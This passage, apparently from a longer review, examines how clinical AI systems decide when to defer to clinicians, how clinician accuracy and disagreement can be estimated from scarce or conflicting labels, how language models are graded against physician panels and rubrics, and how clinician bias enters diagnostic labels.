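CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) has a simpler task because its only input for a new patient is the diagnostic software's confidence score, not the image. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed it for software that a hospital cannot retrain, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a study funded by Google.

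To set up CoDoC, a developer collects a tuning set of past cases, each with the software's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC estimates how often the clinician and the software were right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. The developer chooses how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better on that weighting. Because few cases share the same score, CoDoC smooths the estimates by counting nearby cases too, so a case scored 0.41 also counts towards the estimate at 0.40. Smoothing made little difference with large tuning sets but helped with small ones.

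For British breast screening, the researchers fitted CoDoC on 12,169 mammograms, including 243 cancers, and used a larger set to choose among versions. They tested it on 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The usual process, with two readers and sometimes a third opinion, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC chose between the software and that process, sensitivity was 68.3%, specificity was 96.9%, and readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

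At another setting, sensitivity rose to 71.0% but specificity fell to 95.1%. The researchers count this specificity as non-inferior because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. In this test set, the change meant about 14 more cancers found and 250 more false alarms, so the result at the first setting is more convincing.

CoDoC does not model individual readers, yet it improved on the sensitivity, specificity or both of every reader whose opinions were not used to tune it. Knowing how clinicians in general perform at each score may therefore be enough for a useful deferral rule.

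In some cases, no amount of data about clinicians would help. CoDoC improved three of five commercial programs for tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues tuned the deferral rule on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate score ranges, but still found almost nothing to gain. A rule that also used the image might do better if the radiologists beat the software on some kinds of X-ray.

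### Twenty diseased cases

Suppose a hospital wants to model one clinician, Dr Lund, who found the disease in 16 of 20 patients who had it. Her estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion) of about 58% to 92%. The hospital's model has a sensitivity of 85%, well inside that range, so the hospital can't tell which of them finds more disease.

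If Lund continued to find 80%, the interval would exclude 85% after about 200 diseased cases. In the British test set, 1.6% of women had cancer, so a reader would need about 12,500 mammograms with known outcomes to include that many cancers. The 243 cancers used to fit CoDoC would barely be enough to compare one reader with the model.

Applying the deferral rule is even harder, because it concerns particular cases. Perhaps Lund found all 12 of the obvious lesions and 4 of the 8 faint ones. The decision to defer depends mainly on how she does on faint lesions, and the interval for 4 out of 8 is 22% to 78%.

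### Borrowing from colleagues

A common remedy is to start from what is known about Lund's colleagues. If they find about 85% of disease, the developer can add 20 imaginary cases to her record, 17 of them found. Her estimated detection rate becomes (16 + 17)/(20 + 20), or 82.5%. If we count the imaginary cases as her own, the interval narrows to about 68% to 91%, which still includes 85%. One more miss would now lower the estimate by 2 points, compared with almost 4 without the imaginary cases.

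The right number of cases to borrow depends on how much colleagues differ. Adding 20 cases amounts to assuming that their true sensitivities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, the colleagues' average should count for about 80 cases. To estimate this spread, the developer needs long records from some colleagues. Chan et al. found differences in skill among radiologists, which is a reason not to assume the spread is small.

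Borrowing cases misrepresents an unusual clinician by pulling their estimate toward the average. Suppose Dr Brandt found the disease in only 8 of 20 cases. Adding the same 20 borrowed cases raises his estimated detection rate from 40% to 62.5%. If the model's rate on these cases is 60%, the system will defer to Brandt, although his own record suggests the model is much better. For a clinician who found all 20, the estimate would fall from 100% to 92.5%.

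The distortion shrinks as records grow. If Brandt had found 80 of 200, the estimate would be 44%. Until then, the system would send him patients it should have kept. The developer could notice the problem sooner, because if the assumptions about colleagues applied to him, he would find 8 or fewer out of 20 less than 1% of the time.

### Getting more out of few labels

A clinician's confusion matrix is a table of how often they give each answer for each true diagnosis. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use it to combine a person's answer i with a model's probabilities:

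P(diagnosis j | answer i, model) ∝ C(i, j) × m(j)

C(i, j) is the chance that the clinician answers i when the truth is j, and m(j) is the model's probability for j, corrected for overconfidence. Suppose the model gives a disease a 30% probability, and a clinician with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% diagnoses it. Multiplying C by m gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for disease and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for no disease, so the combined probability of disease is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. Unlike deferral, this method saves no clinician time, because a clinician has to read every case.

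Kerrigan and colleagues report that ten labelled examples can be enough to estimate the settings. They tested the method on photographs in 10 or 16 categories, so ten examples give at most one per category on average, and most of the matrix has to come from prior assumptions. They centred their prior on the model's own training accuracy, which means the method starts from the assumption that the person is about as accurate as the model. They also drew each image's human label at random from many online workers, rather than using one person's labels throughout. Ten labels may therefore describe an average worker reasonably well without revealing one doctor's particular weaknesses.

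The formula also assumes that, for a given true diagnosis, the person's answer is unrelated to the model's output. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that this assumption allows an ordinary confusion matrix to represent the person. If the same faint lesions mislead both the person and the model, the formula gives their agreement too much weight. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence between the two in their photographs, but it could well be stronger for a model trained on clinicians' labels.

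Another option is to predict the labels that the expert never gave. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a network on the first group to predict whether the person would be wrong, then used its predictions to label the second. This is easier than predicting the person's answer, because the deferral loss uses only whether the expert was right. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the human answers alone and 95.1% for the two-network design. But the predicted labels contain no new information about the person, and any mistaken pattern in the first group spreads to the second.

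Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use one network to predict missing labels for many experts. For each expert, the network takes a few images with the correct answers and the expert's answers, and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the expert. It uses that list to predict whether the expert will be right about a new image. A second network learns from these predictions when to defer, and can adapt to a new expert from 50 graded examples.

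They tested this on ten simulated experts, each of whom always recognized eight of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and was always wrong on the others. With 100 labels per expert, accuracy was about 89%, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82.0% for the experts alone. A version that pooled the experts and ignored their differences reached 85.8%, so about three-quarters of the gain over the classifier did not require modeling experts individually.

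Ramgolam and colleagues also report two conditions that could be difficult to meet in a hospital. First, the initial labels have to be "clean", meaning that an expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on a given type of image. A radiologist who catches a faint nodule one day and misses a similar one the next would break this condition. Second, the experts have to be good enough. When each expert recognized only two categories, every version of the system did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 points.

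A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which cases clinicians label. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method for choosing which expert to query on each training case, and with what probability. It uses at most one expert per case, and its accuracy was comparable to that of training with every expert's answers. For Lund, it makes sense to ask about more faint lesions than obvious ones, since her answers on faint lesions are more likely to change the deferral decision. But the developer must correct for this sampling, or the estimate of her accuracy will be too low.

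None of these experiments fitted a model to a single real clinician.

| Method | Human decisions used | Humans alone | Humans and model together | Whose decisions they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC, British screening | 12,169 cases for fitting, more for choosing a version | Sensitivity 67.6%, specificity 96.1% | Sensitivity 68.3%, specificity 96.9% | Many screening readers |
| Confusion matrix, Kerrigan and colleagues | As few as 10 | 95.4% correct | 97.2% correct | Online workers, mixed at random |
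| Predicted labels, Mozannar and Sontag | 5,000 | 95.2% correct | 96.3% correct | Online workers, mixed at random |
| Population of experts, Ramgolam and colleagues | 100 per expert | 82.0% correct | About 89% correct | Simulated experts |

The confusion-matrix accuracies are from the main comparison and do not necessarily reflect a fit to only ten labels.

### Drift, rare diseases and the ward

A clinician's record also goes out of date. Suppose Lund finds 16 of 20 one year and 18 of 20 the next. She may have improved, but the interval for the second year, 70% to 97%, overlaps heavily with the first. Using only the recent year leaves the developer with too few cases, but an estimate based on both years may no longer describe her. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this with a method that keeps learning as cases arrive and allows for changes in which experts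 are available. The paper demonstrates the method with synthetic experts.

Deferral can make drift harder to detect. If the system stops sending Lund obvious lesions, it gets no new evidence about how well she reads them. Sending her a small random share of those cases would help but reduce the time saved.

Every estimate takes longer when the disease is rare. An American test of CoDoC with a different developer's software had only 26 cancers for tuning. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The specificity figure is based on thousands of healthy women, but the sensitivity figure probably represents 29 of 30 cancers detected, which gives a Wilson interval of 83% to 99%.

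Dvijotham and colleagues also report that CoDoC beat both the software and the clinicians at a new American site after tuning on 40 local cases. At that site's cancer rate, 40 random cases would usually include one cancer or none, so the researchers presumably chose a set with more. To tune CoDoC the same way, a hospital would first have to identify some of its own cancer cases.

Researchers can get more diseased cases by asking clinicians to read a selected set in a test room, but clinicians may read differently there, as the EGD-CXR radiologist seems to have done without clinical information. CoDoC avoids part of this problem by using readings from routine screening, but those readers were not working with CoDoC. A reader who receives only deferred cases sees a different mix of patients and knows that the software passed them on, which could make the reader more careful or more likely to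 report disease. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such effects requires prospective studies.

### Simulated clinicians

Some researchers test systems on simulated clinicians because real ones are expensive to recruit. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists who review an AI system's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress. It generates 480,000 decisions from 276 recorded interviews, with 10,000 decisions for each of 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and reviewing style. Its main finding is that an extra confirmation click before overriding the AI raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 22.9 percentage points.

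No psychologist took part, and the result follows from how the researchers programmed the simulation. The published algorithm gives each action a weight, which for a patient at moderate risk might be 0.5 for accepting the rating and 0.3 for overriding it with a higher one. The program rescales these weights to probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5% and uses them to pick an action at random. To represent the confirmation click, it then changes an override to an acceptance if the override's probability was below a set threshold. In this example, a threshold of 40% raises the acceptance rate from 62.5% to 100%, while a threshold of 30% has no effect.

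The 22.9 points therefore reflect the settings the researchers chose. A higher acceptance rate wouldn't necessarily be good for patients either, because accepting a wrong rating counts the same as accepting a right one. The researchers also conclude that the click takes negligible mental effort, since 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, but that figure measures how long the software took.

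Cenacchi and colleagues recognize that their simulated clinicians are much simpler than real ones. They recommend labelling such results as simulated, running a small pilot with clinicians, and refitting the settings to what those clinicians do. For now, SimClinician is useful for finding software faults and planning a study. Before trusting its predictions, we would need to see it predict how new clinicians respond to a change in the screen better than a guess based on their average override rate.

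A first check would need fairly little data. If the click really raised acceptance from 50% to 73%, a study of about 70 decisions with it and 70 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need to be larger if psychologists differed a lot in how often they override.

### Advisers fitted to one person

An AI adviser leaves the decision with the clinician, so it has to predict how they will respond as well as whether they are right. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes advisers fitted to one user. The user first makes an independent judgement, and the adviser offers advice only if it is likely to be worth the time it takes to consider. To learn when that is, the adviser needs data on the user's decisions, their confidence, and how often they accept advice that contradicts them.

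Suppose the adviser and a clinician disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the adviser is right on 60. If the clinician accepts half of its advice regardless of who is right, they correct 30 errors and introduce 20, for a net gain of 10. If the burden of considering each piece of advice is as bad as 0.05 of an error, the total burden is equivalent to 5 errors, and the advice is worth giving. If the clinician accepts only 10% of it, the net gain is 2 and the advice is not worth giving. The break-even acceptance rate is 25%.

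The acceptance rate is even harder to estimate than sensitivity, because only disagreements are informative. If the clinician and the adviser disagree on a tenth of cases, it takes 200 cases to get 20 disagreements. A clinician who accepted advice in 6 of those 20 would have an estimated acceptance rate of 30%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. That interval includes the break-even point, so the developer still wouldn't know whether the adviser should give advice. The developer could use colleagues' data again, but would then be fitting the adviser partly to them.

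Wolczynski and colleagues report that their personalized advisers added more value than the alternatives in tests that combined real datasets with simulated human behaviour. The simulation draws on earlier research into how people take advice, so it has a better basis than hand-set rules. But it can't show that a particular doctor will behave as predicted, or will continue to after learning that the adviser offers advice only when it is predicted to help. A trial could randomly assign clinicians to an adviser fitted to them or to one fitted to their colleagues' average, and compare their final decisions on new patients. If the two groups did equally well, the individual data would not have been worth collecting.

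## Whose judgement sets the standard when clinicians disagree?

An advisory model fitted to one clinician needs only that clinician's record, but most developers build one model for everybody. They need a single answer for each case to train and grade the model, and clinicians often disagree on what that answer should be.

In *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), two ophthalmologists grading the same retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale agreed 55.4% of the time. Doctors who graded the same photograph again later repeated their own earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from other specialties. Agreement (kappa) was 0.34 among pathologists examining breast lesions, 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major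 depression, and 0.085 among clinicians looking for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports.

Much of the disagreement comes from hard cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels (kappa) was 0.61 on ordinary images of skin lesions but 0.08 on images that neural networks got wrong.

The way researchers collect readers' answers also matters. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares one program's decisions about cell nuclei with those of five readers, each working under two annotation set-ups. In 19.6% of 5,188 paired readings, the reader agreed with the program under one set-up and disagreed under the other, although the program's answers were the same in both.

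### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects a model. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. Within the Glasgow data, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two readers, was 0.383.

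They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from HiRID, a separate intensive-care database. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who survived (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

A patient's grade therefore depended heavily on whose judgement the model had learned. One consultant gave the middle grade, C, to 2 of the 60 patients and E to 6, while another gave C to 22 and E to 1. Their models reproduced this difference in the new patients, giving E to 11.2% and 1.5% of them respectively. Both consultants had graded consistently enough for a model to reproduce their grades well.

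Differences between the consultants probably don't explain all of the disagreement between the models. Sixty records is a very small sample, and the second consultant's model had only one example of an E. Two models trained on different samples of the same consultant's grades would also disagree somewhat.

Combining all 11 consultants' grades by majority vote did not help. The resulting model had an F1 score of 0.254 on the HiRID records, while a model based on a vote among only the consultants whose grades were easiest for a model to learn scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking "learnability" before seeking a consensus.

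This advice needs caution because a consultant who graded every patient A would be perfectly learnable. The scoring also favoured consultants who used the ends of the scale, since only A counted as correct for survivors and only E for patients who died. Two of the three most learnable consultants had the models most likely to recommend discharge. When the researchers averaged predictions over five hours and accepted a wider range of grades, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full vote.

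They also conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should settle disputes. They didn't know which consultants were senior, so they checked whether the models that did best in Glasgow also did best on HiRID. The correlation was 0.51, but with only 11 consultants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.85. Under the more lenient scoring, the correlation was −0.51. This evidence is too weak to show whether a super expert exists.

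The choice of standard can also change the evidence a model reports for a diagnosis more than the diagnosis itself. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) describes a tool that looks for the visible signs of a common skin cancer. The researchers trained one version on a single dermatologist's labels and another on a consensus. The two versions found the same signs in only 55.5% of test images, although the tool was 96.7% accurate at separating this cancer from other lesions.

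### Five votes on a faint shadow

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine several clinicians' answers into one, and an odd number of readers, such as three or five specialists, avoids ties. Voting works well if the readers are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes.

Suppose the five readers in the earlier example are not equally accurate. Readers A and B, who reported a nodule, are chest specialists with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Readers C, D and E, who did not report one, are generalists with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. The vote is three to two against a nodule.

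We can instead weight each answer by how much more likely it is if there is a nodule than if there isn't. For a specialist who says "nodule", the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For a generalist who says "no nodule", it is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If the odds of a nodule were even before anyone looked, they are now

1 × 9 × 9 × (2/3)³ = 24

or 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. With these figures, one specialist outweighs five generalists.

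Like Kerrigan and colleagues' formula, this calculation assumes that errors are independent. They may not be if A and B trained in the same department and learned the same rule for shadows that cross a rib. If A and B always answer alike, B adds no information and the odds fall to 9 × (2/3)³, or 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. If their shared training makes B give the same answer as A half the time, and B otherwise reads independently, the probability is 82%.

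Assuming even prior odds is also generous for a faint shadow. If only one in ten such shadows is a nodule, the five answers give a probability of 73% when the two specialists' errors are independent and 23% when the two always answer alike. Whether the standard contains "nodule" or "no nodule" would then depend on where those two specialists trained.

Shared training among the generalists has the opposite effect. If C, D and E always answer alike, their three votes count as one, and with even prior odds the probability of a nodule rises to 98%.

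The same choices arise when readers draw outlines. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists studies that kept the area marked by at least one reader, by all readers, or by most readers. It also describes STAPLE, which weights each reader's outline by an estimate of that reader's sensitivity and specificity.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Calculating the weighted answer requires the readers' accuracies, which are hard to estimate when the true answers are unknown. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the accuracies and the true answers together by alternating between two steps, as INTERPOLE does for beliefs. The method starts with provisional answers, such as a majority vote, and uses them to build a confusion matrix for each reader. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to readers who seem reliable.

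This can work because accurate readers agree with each other. Given the figures above and independent errors, the two specialists would give the same answer on 82% of cases, a specialist and a generalist on 58%, and two generalists on 52%. Over many shared cases, the program could identify the specialists without being told who they are.

If the three generalists had trained together and agreed on every case, the program would probably misidentify them as the experts. Repeated answers from one language model pose a similar risk because they are close to a single opinion. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, 24 pathology experts reached concordance on 141 of 180 questions. Llama 3, asked each question with five prompts at its least random setting, reached concordance on all 180.

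In adjudication, the readers discuss a case together until they agree. A reader who saw a shadow can point it out to one who missed it, so adjudication should correct slips that a vote would count as opinions. But it takes specialists' time, a forceful reader can sway the others, and the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

### Modelling 31 ophthalmologists

Guan and colleagues trained their models on individual opinions and tested them against adjudicated grades. At least one ophthalmologist or senior trainee graded each of the 126,522 retinal photographs used for training. For the 3,547 test photographs, three retina specialists graded every image and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers removed these specialists' grades from the training data so that the models could not score well by learning the specialists' personal habits.

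A baseline network trained to predict the doctors' average opinion gave the wrong grade on 23.83% of the test photographs. A second network shared most of its layers but had a separate output for each of 30 ophthalmologists, plus one for everyone who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. Averaging these 31 predictions lowered the error to 21.86%. Learning how much weight to give the prediction for each doctor lowered it to 20.58%, which meant about 115 fewer wrong grades than the baseline.

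By contrast, training the baseline on labels from a later method related to Dawid and Skene's lowered the error only to 23.74%. In this dataset, predicting each doctor's labels separately helped much more than cleaning up the labels before training.

The weights partly address the problem of doctors who trained together. For each photograph, the program combines its predictions for the doctors who did not grade it and adjusts their weights so that the result better matches the grades from those who did. A doctor who makes different errors from the rest tends to get more weight, because that doctor's opinion adds information. But the target is still the colleagues' grades, so a doctor who was right when everyone else was wrong would get no extra weight for it.

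Guan and colleagues also show that a model can be much better than the people who labelled its data. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with varying proportions of the labels deliberately made wrong. It misread 1.01% of new digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, the right digit was the most common label for its images, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong digit, so the network could still learn it.

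This weakens the objection that a model can be no better than the clinicians it copies, but only where their errors are random. More data would not correct an error that most of those clinicians share.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also refuse to choose one answer. Deslandes and colleagues suggest endometriosis labels that record how expert opinions were split, instead of a forced yes or no. For the faint shadow, the label would be "40% nodule". *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) goes further by keeping disagreements as a finding instead of resolving them. Two oncologists independently judged its 50 cancer-treatment cases.

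Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, present a method for grading models that uses the spread of opinion among clinicians. They worked with photographs of skin conditions, for which several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses. The usual way to combine these rankings is to give a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, and so on.

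In one example, six dermatologists listed possible diagnoses for a dark lesion. Five included melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Four included haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and most of them ranked it first. If tied diagnoses each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.3, so the standard answer is haemangioma. A model whose three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma would get full marks.

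Stutz and colleagues instead draw many possible distributions of opinion around the observed one and score the model by the share of draws in which its suggestions include the leading diagnosis. The model that left out melanoma now scores 0.70 or 0.52, depending on which of two statistical methods they use. A model that listed both scores 1.00 or 0.99.

The developer uses a reliability setting to choose how much to trust the readers, and higher trust makes the draws vary less. Under one of the two methods, if the vote on the faint shadow counts as five votes, "nodule" leads in 31% of draws, so a model that reports a nodule earns 0.31 of a mark. If the same split counts as 50 votes, the model earns 0.08, whereas a majority vote would give it zero.

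The leading diagnosis was uncertain for at least a quarter of all cases in the dataset, and a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between draws. Standard grading usually overestimated performance. When the researchers also scored the second and third diagnoses, the ranking of their four models changed.

Nobody knows the right reliability setting, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of them. They use one setting for all dermatologists, so the method would count a specialist and a generalist equally. They also assume independent errors, which they call a simplification. A 40% label can mean that the image is ambiguous or that three people missed something. More or better readers can reduce the uncertainty from missed findings, but reducing the uncertainty from an ambiguous image requires new information, such as a CT scan.

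*STABLEVAL* (2026) combines two of these ideas. It estimates a confusion matrix for each reader, which can show who is strict or lenient, and keeps a measure of how ambiguous each case remains.

| How the five readings are combined | Answer for the faint shadow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No nodule | Treats specialists and generalists alike |
| Discussion | Whatever the readers settle on | One reader may sway the rest |
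| Weighting by known accuracy | 96% nodule | Needs accuracies and independent errors |
| The same, if the specialists always answer alike | 73% nodule | Needs to know how far errors are shared |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 96% nodule, if it estimates the accuracies correctly | Can mistake shared errors for skill |
| Spread of opinion | 40% nodule | Doesn't show why the readers differ |

The weighted answers assume even prior odds.

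### Script concordance tests

Language models answer many open questions about patients that no biopsy or scan can settle, so researchers often grade the models against physicians' opinions.

A script concordance test measures how new information changes a belief. Each item gives an uncertain situation, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the diagnosis's likelihood or the treatment's merit, from −2 (much lower) to +2 (much higher). The scoring key comes from a panel. For a test on pain in older patients, described in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, the panel was 13 geriatricians who had not helped write the questions.

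An answer's score is usually the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose the proposal is that the faint shadow is a cancer, and the new fact is that an X-ray from three years ago shows the same shadow. Of 13 panel members, 3 choose −2, 6 choose −1, 3 choose 0 and 1 chooses +1. The answer −1 then earns full marks, −2 and 0 earn half, and +1 earns a sixth.

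The test doesn't measure a clinician's initial belief. A clinician who thought cancer 10% likely and one who thought it 60% likely could both answer −1 and get full marks. The test also penalizes an answer that is in the right direction but stronger than the panel's, even if the panel is too timid.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents 750 such questions from ten datasets, with answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o even though it works through a problem in steps before it answers.

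ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that the published version tested ten models and reached a similar conclusion. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the shortfall to overconfidence. That would fit the scoring rule, because a model that often answered −2 or +2 where the panel preferred −1 or +1 would lose marks even if it always got the direction right. The four models named above date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

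### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric lists what a good answer should include or avoid, usually with points for each item. HealthBench, the best-known example in medicine, has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics from 262 physicians in 60 countries. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average score on it within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

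Grading with a rubric requires judgement twice, first when physicians choose the items and again when someone decides whether an answer meets them. A language model often makes the second decision because there are so many answers to check. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested this approach on 30 models. Three clinical experts also graded 108 of the answers. Pairs of experts agreed on 69% to 78% of ratings, depending on the aspect of the answer, and the language model agreed with the experts about as often.

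The automatic grader thus agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did, but those percentages are less impressive after correcting for chance. If the experts had marked 70% of items as met, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and an observed agreement of 78% would be a kappa of only 0.48. Random differences between graders mostly cancel out over thousands of items, but a grader who is consistently lenient towards a certain style of answer could change which model ranks first.

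### Agreement with a physician's corrections

With a clinician in the loop, a developer can also measure how much the clinician changes the model's output. Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots*, save a language model's report on a skin image before a physician edits it, then compare the two versions. Saving the original is useful in itself because many systems overwrite it.

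The main diagnosis was the same before and after editing in 15 of 21 cases (71.4%). Agreement was 100% on the loosest measure, which counts a case as a match if any diagnosis in the model's report, main or alternative, resembles any diagnosis in the physician's final report. If the model had listed haemangioma first and melanoma last, and the physician had reversed them, the case would count as full agreement, although the patient would need very different care.

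The physician also starts from the model's list. If the physician leaves in one plausible alternative, the case counts as a match, even if the physician would never have thought of that diagnosis alone. Only one physician corrected each case, and one kept the main diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases while the other kept it in 2 of 5. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of complete cases (21 and 19) and the share with a reordered diagnosis (23.8% and 36.8%). A fairer test would have a second physician diagnose the same patients without seeing the model's report.

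### Scoring higher than the physicians

A model can outscore every physician on a test whose answer key comes from physicians, even if it has no more medical knowledge than they do. In the script concordance example, the 13 panel members would average 71% if we marked them against their own key, while a model that always picked the panel's most popular answer would get 100%.

The effect is strongest where opinion is most divided. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that in such cases an expert may score no better than someone who answers at random. Suppose clinicians in general split 60 to 40 on a set of yes-or-no cases, and the majority vote of five of them sets the answer for each. Another clinician from the same group would match that answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 68% for a model that always gave the more common opinion.

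Rubrics can also create a gap by rewarding long lists. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd criticizes a result from Brodeur and colleagues in which a model scored 89% and physicians 34%. The rubric added up points for 22 items and took nothing off for excess, so a busy physician who wrote down only the right next few steps would score badly. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier study with different graders. When Brodeur and colleagues compared the model directly with two attending physicians on emergency patients, the model scored 67% at triage and the physicians scored 50% to 55%. By admission, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

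Scoring a model by its agreement with a divided panel can also make it look worse than it is. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, language models chose the same breast cancer treatment as most of an international panel on 54% to 64% of questions. When the panel's second choice also counted, agreement rose to between 77% and 89%.

One remedy is to judge models and physicians by the same measure. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues propose comparing how far a model differs from the experts with how far the experts differ from each other. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of three dermatologists at a time, so that none of them helps set the standard they are scored against. This requires complete records from all three, and only 78 of 716 cases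 qualified. Those 78 were harder than the excluded gradable cases, with more possible diagnoses and less confident dermatologists.

Another approach is to ask whether a model is uncertain about the same cases as physicians. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests models on judging how urgently a patient needs care. On its 217 ambiguous cases, physicians agreed barely more than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.041. No model came close to reproducing the spread of their answers, and every model concentrated on fewer options. Yet replacing a physician on the panel with some of the models raised the panel's overall agreement, which the benchmark counts in those models' favour. A model that always gave the middle answer would do well on that measure without reflecting how divided the physicians were.

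Neither remedy can show whether a model that disagrees with the panel is wrong or has detected something the panel missed. Deciding that requires evidence from outside the panel, as with the opacity that GazeX reported behind the heart. Researchers need to score the physicians against that evidence too.

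## How do clinicians' biases become part of the standard, and can patient outcomes replace it?

A majority vote can't remove a bias that most clinicians share. The bias may also enter the data before a panel sees the case, when someone decides whom to test and what to write down.

### From the bedside to the label

Sepsis, in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection, shows how a decision to test can become part of a diagnosis. The criteria for children require a suspected or confirmed infection, and in practice an infection counts as suspected when a physician has ordered a test. According to Sokol and colleagues, the child also needs an organ dysfunction score of at least two.

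Suppose two children have the same infection and both score two. The physician orders a blood culture for one, but attributes the other's symptoms to dehydration and orders nothing. In the records, only the first child has sepsis. A model trained on such records learns partly to recognize sepsis and partly to recognize which children physicians suspect of having it. If its inputs include the test order, the model could perform well mainly by detecting that order, and would then warn physicians about children they already suspected of having sepsis.

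A laboratory result can't simply replace the order. Physicians sometimes diagnose sepsis even when a culture shows no bacteria, because the test can't detect the infection or because they assume the result is wrong. Sokol and colleagues note that this "culture-negative" sepsis has no generally accepted definition.

Bias also affects what clinicians write down. Suppose a patient arrives with nausea and a burning feeling in the chest, and the physician quickly settles on acid reflux. If the bias is premature closure, the physician orders no blood test for heart damage, so the record the model learns from contains nothing to contradict the diagnosis. If it is anchoring, the physician may order the test, get a raised result, explain it away and still write "reflux". The model then receives the evidence with a label that trains it to ignore that evidence.

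Using clinicians with more experience to label the data may not help. According to Sokol and colleagues, these two biases seem to affect doctors at every level of experience and appear more common in experts.

Labels are especially exposed to bias when they depend on how a clinician interprets a patient's account, as with pain, which has no objective marker. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, review the evidence on clinicians. In one study, half of the White medical trainees surveyed held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. In an emergency department where men and women had similar pain scores, 56% of the men received an opioid, compared with 45% of the women. The wider evidence is less consistent on sex than on race, but a model trained on that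 department's prescriptions would learn to recommend opioids less often for women than for men with similar pain.

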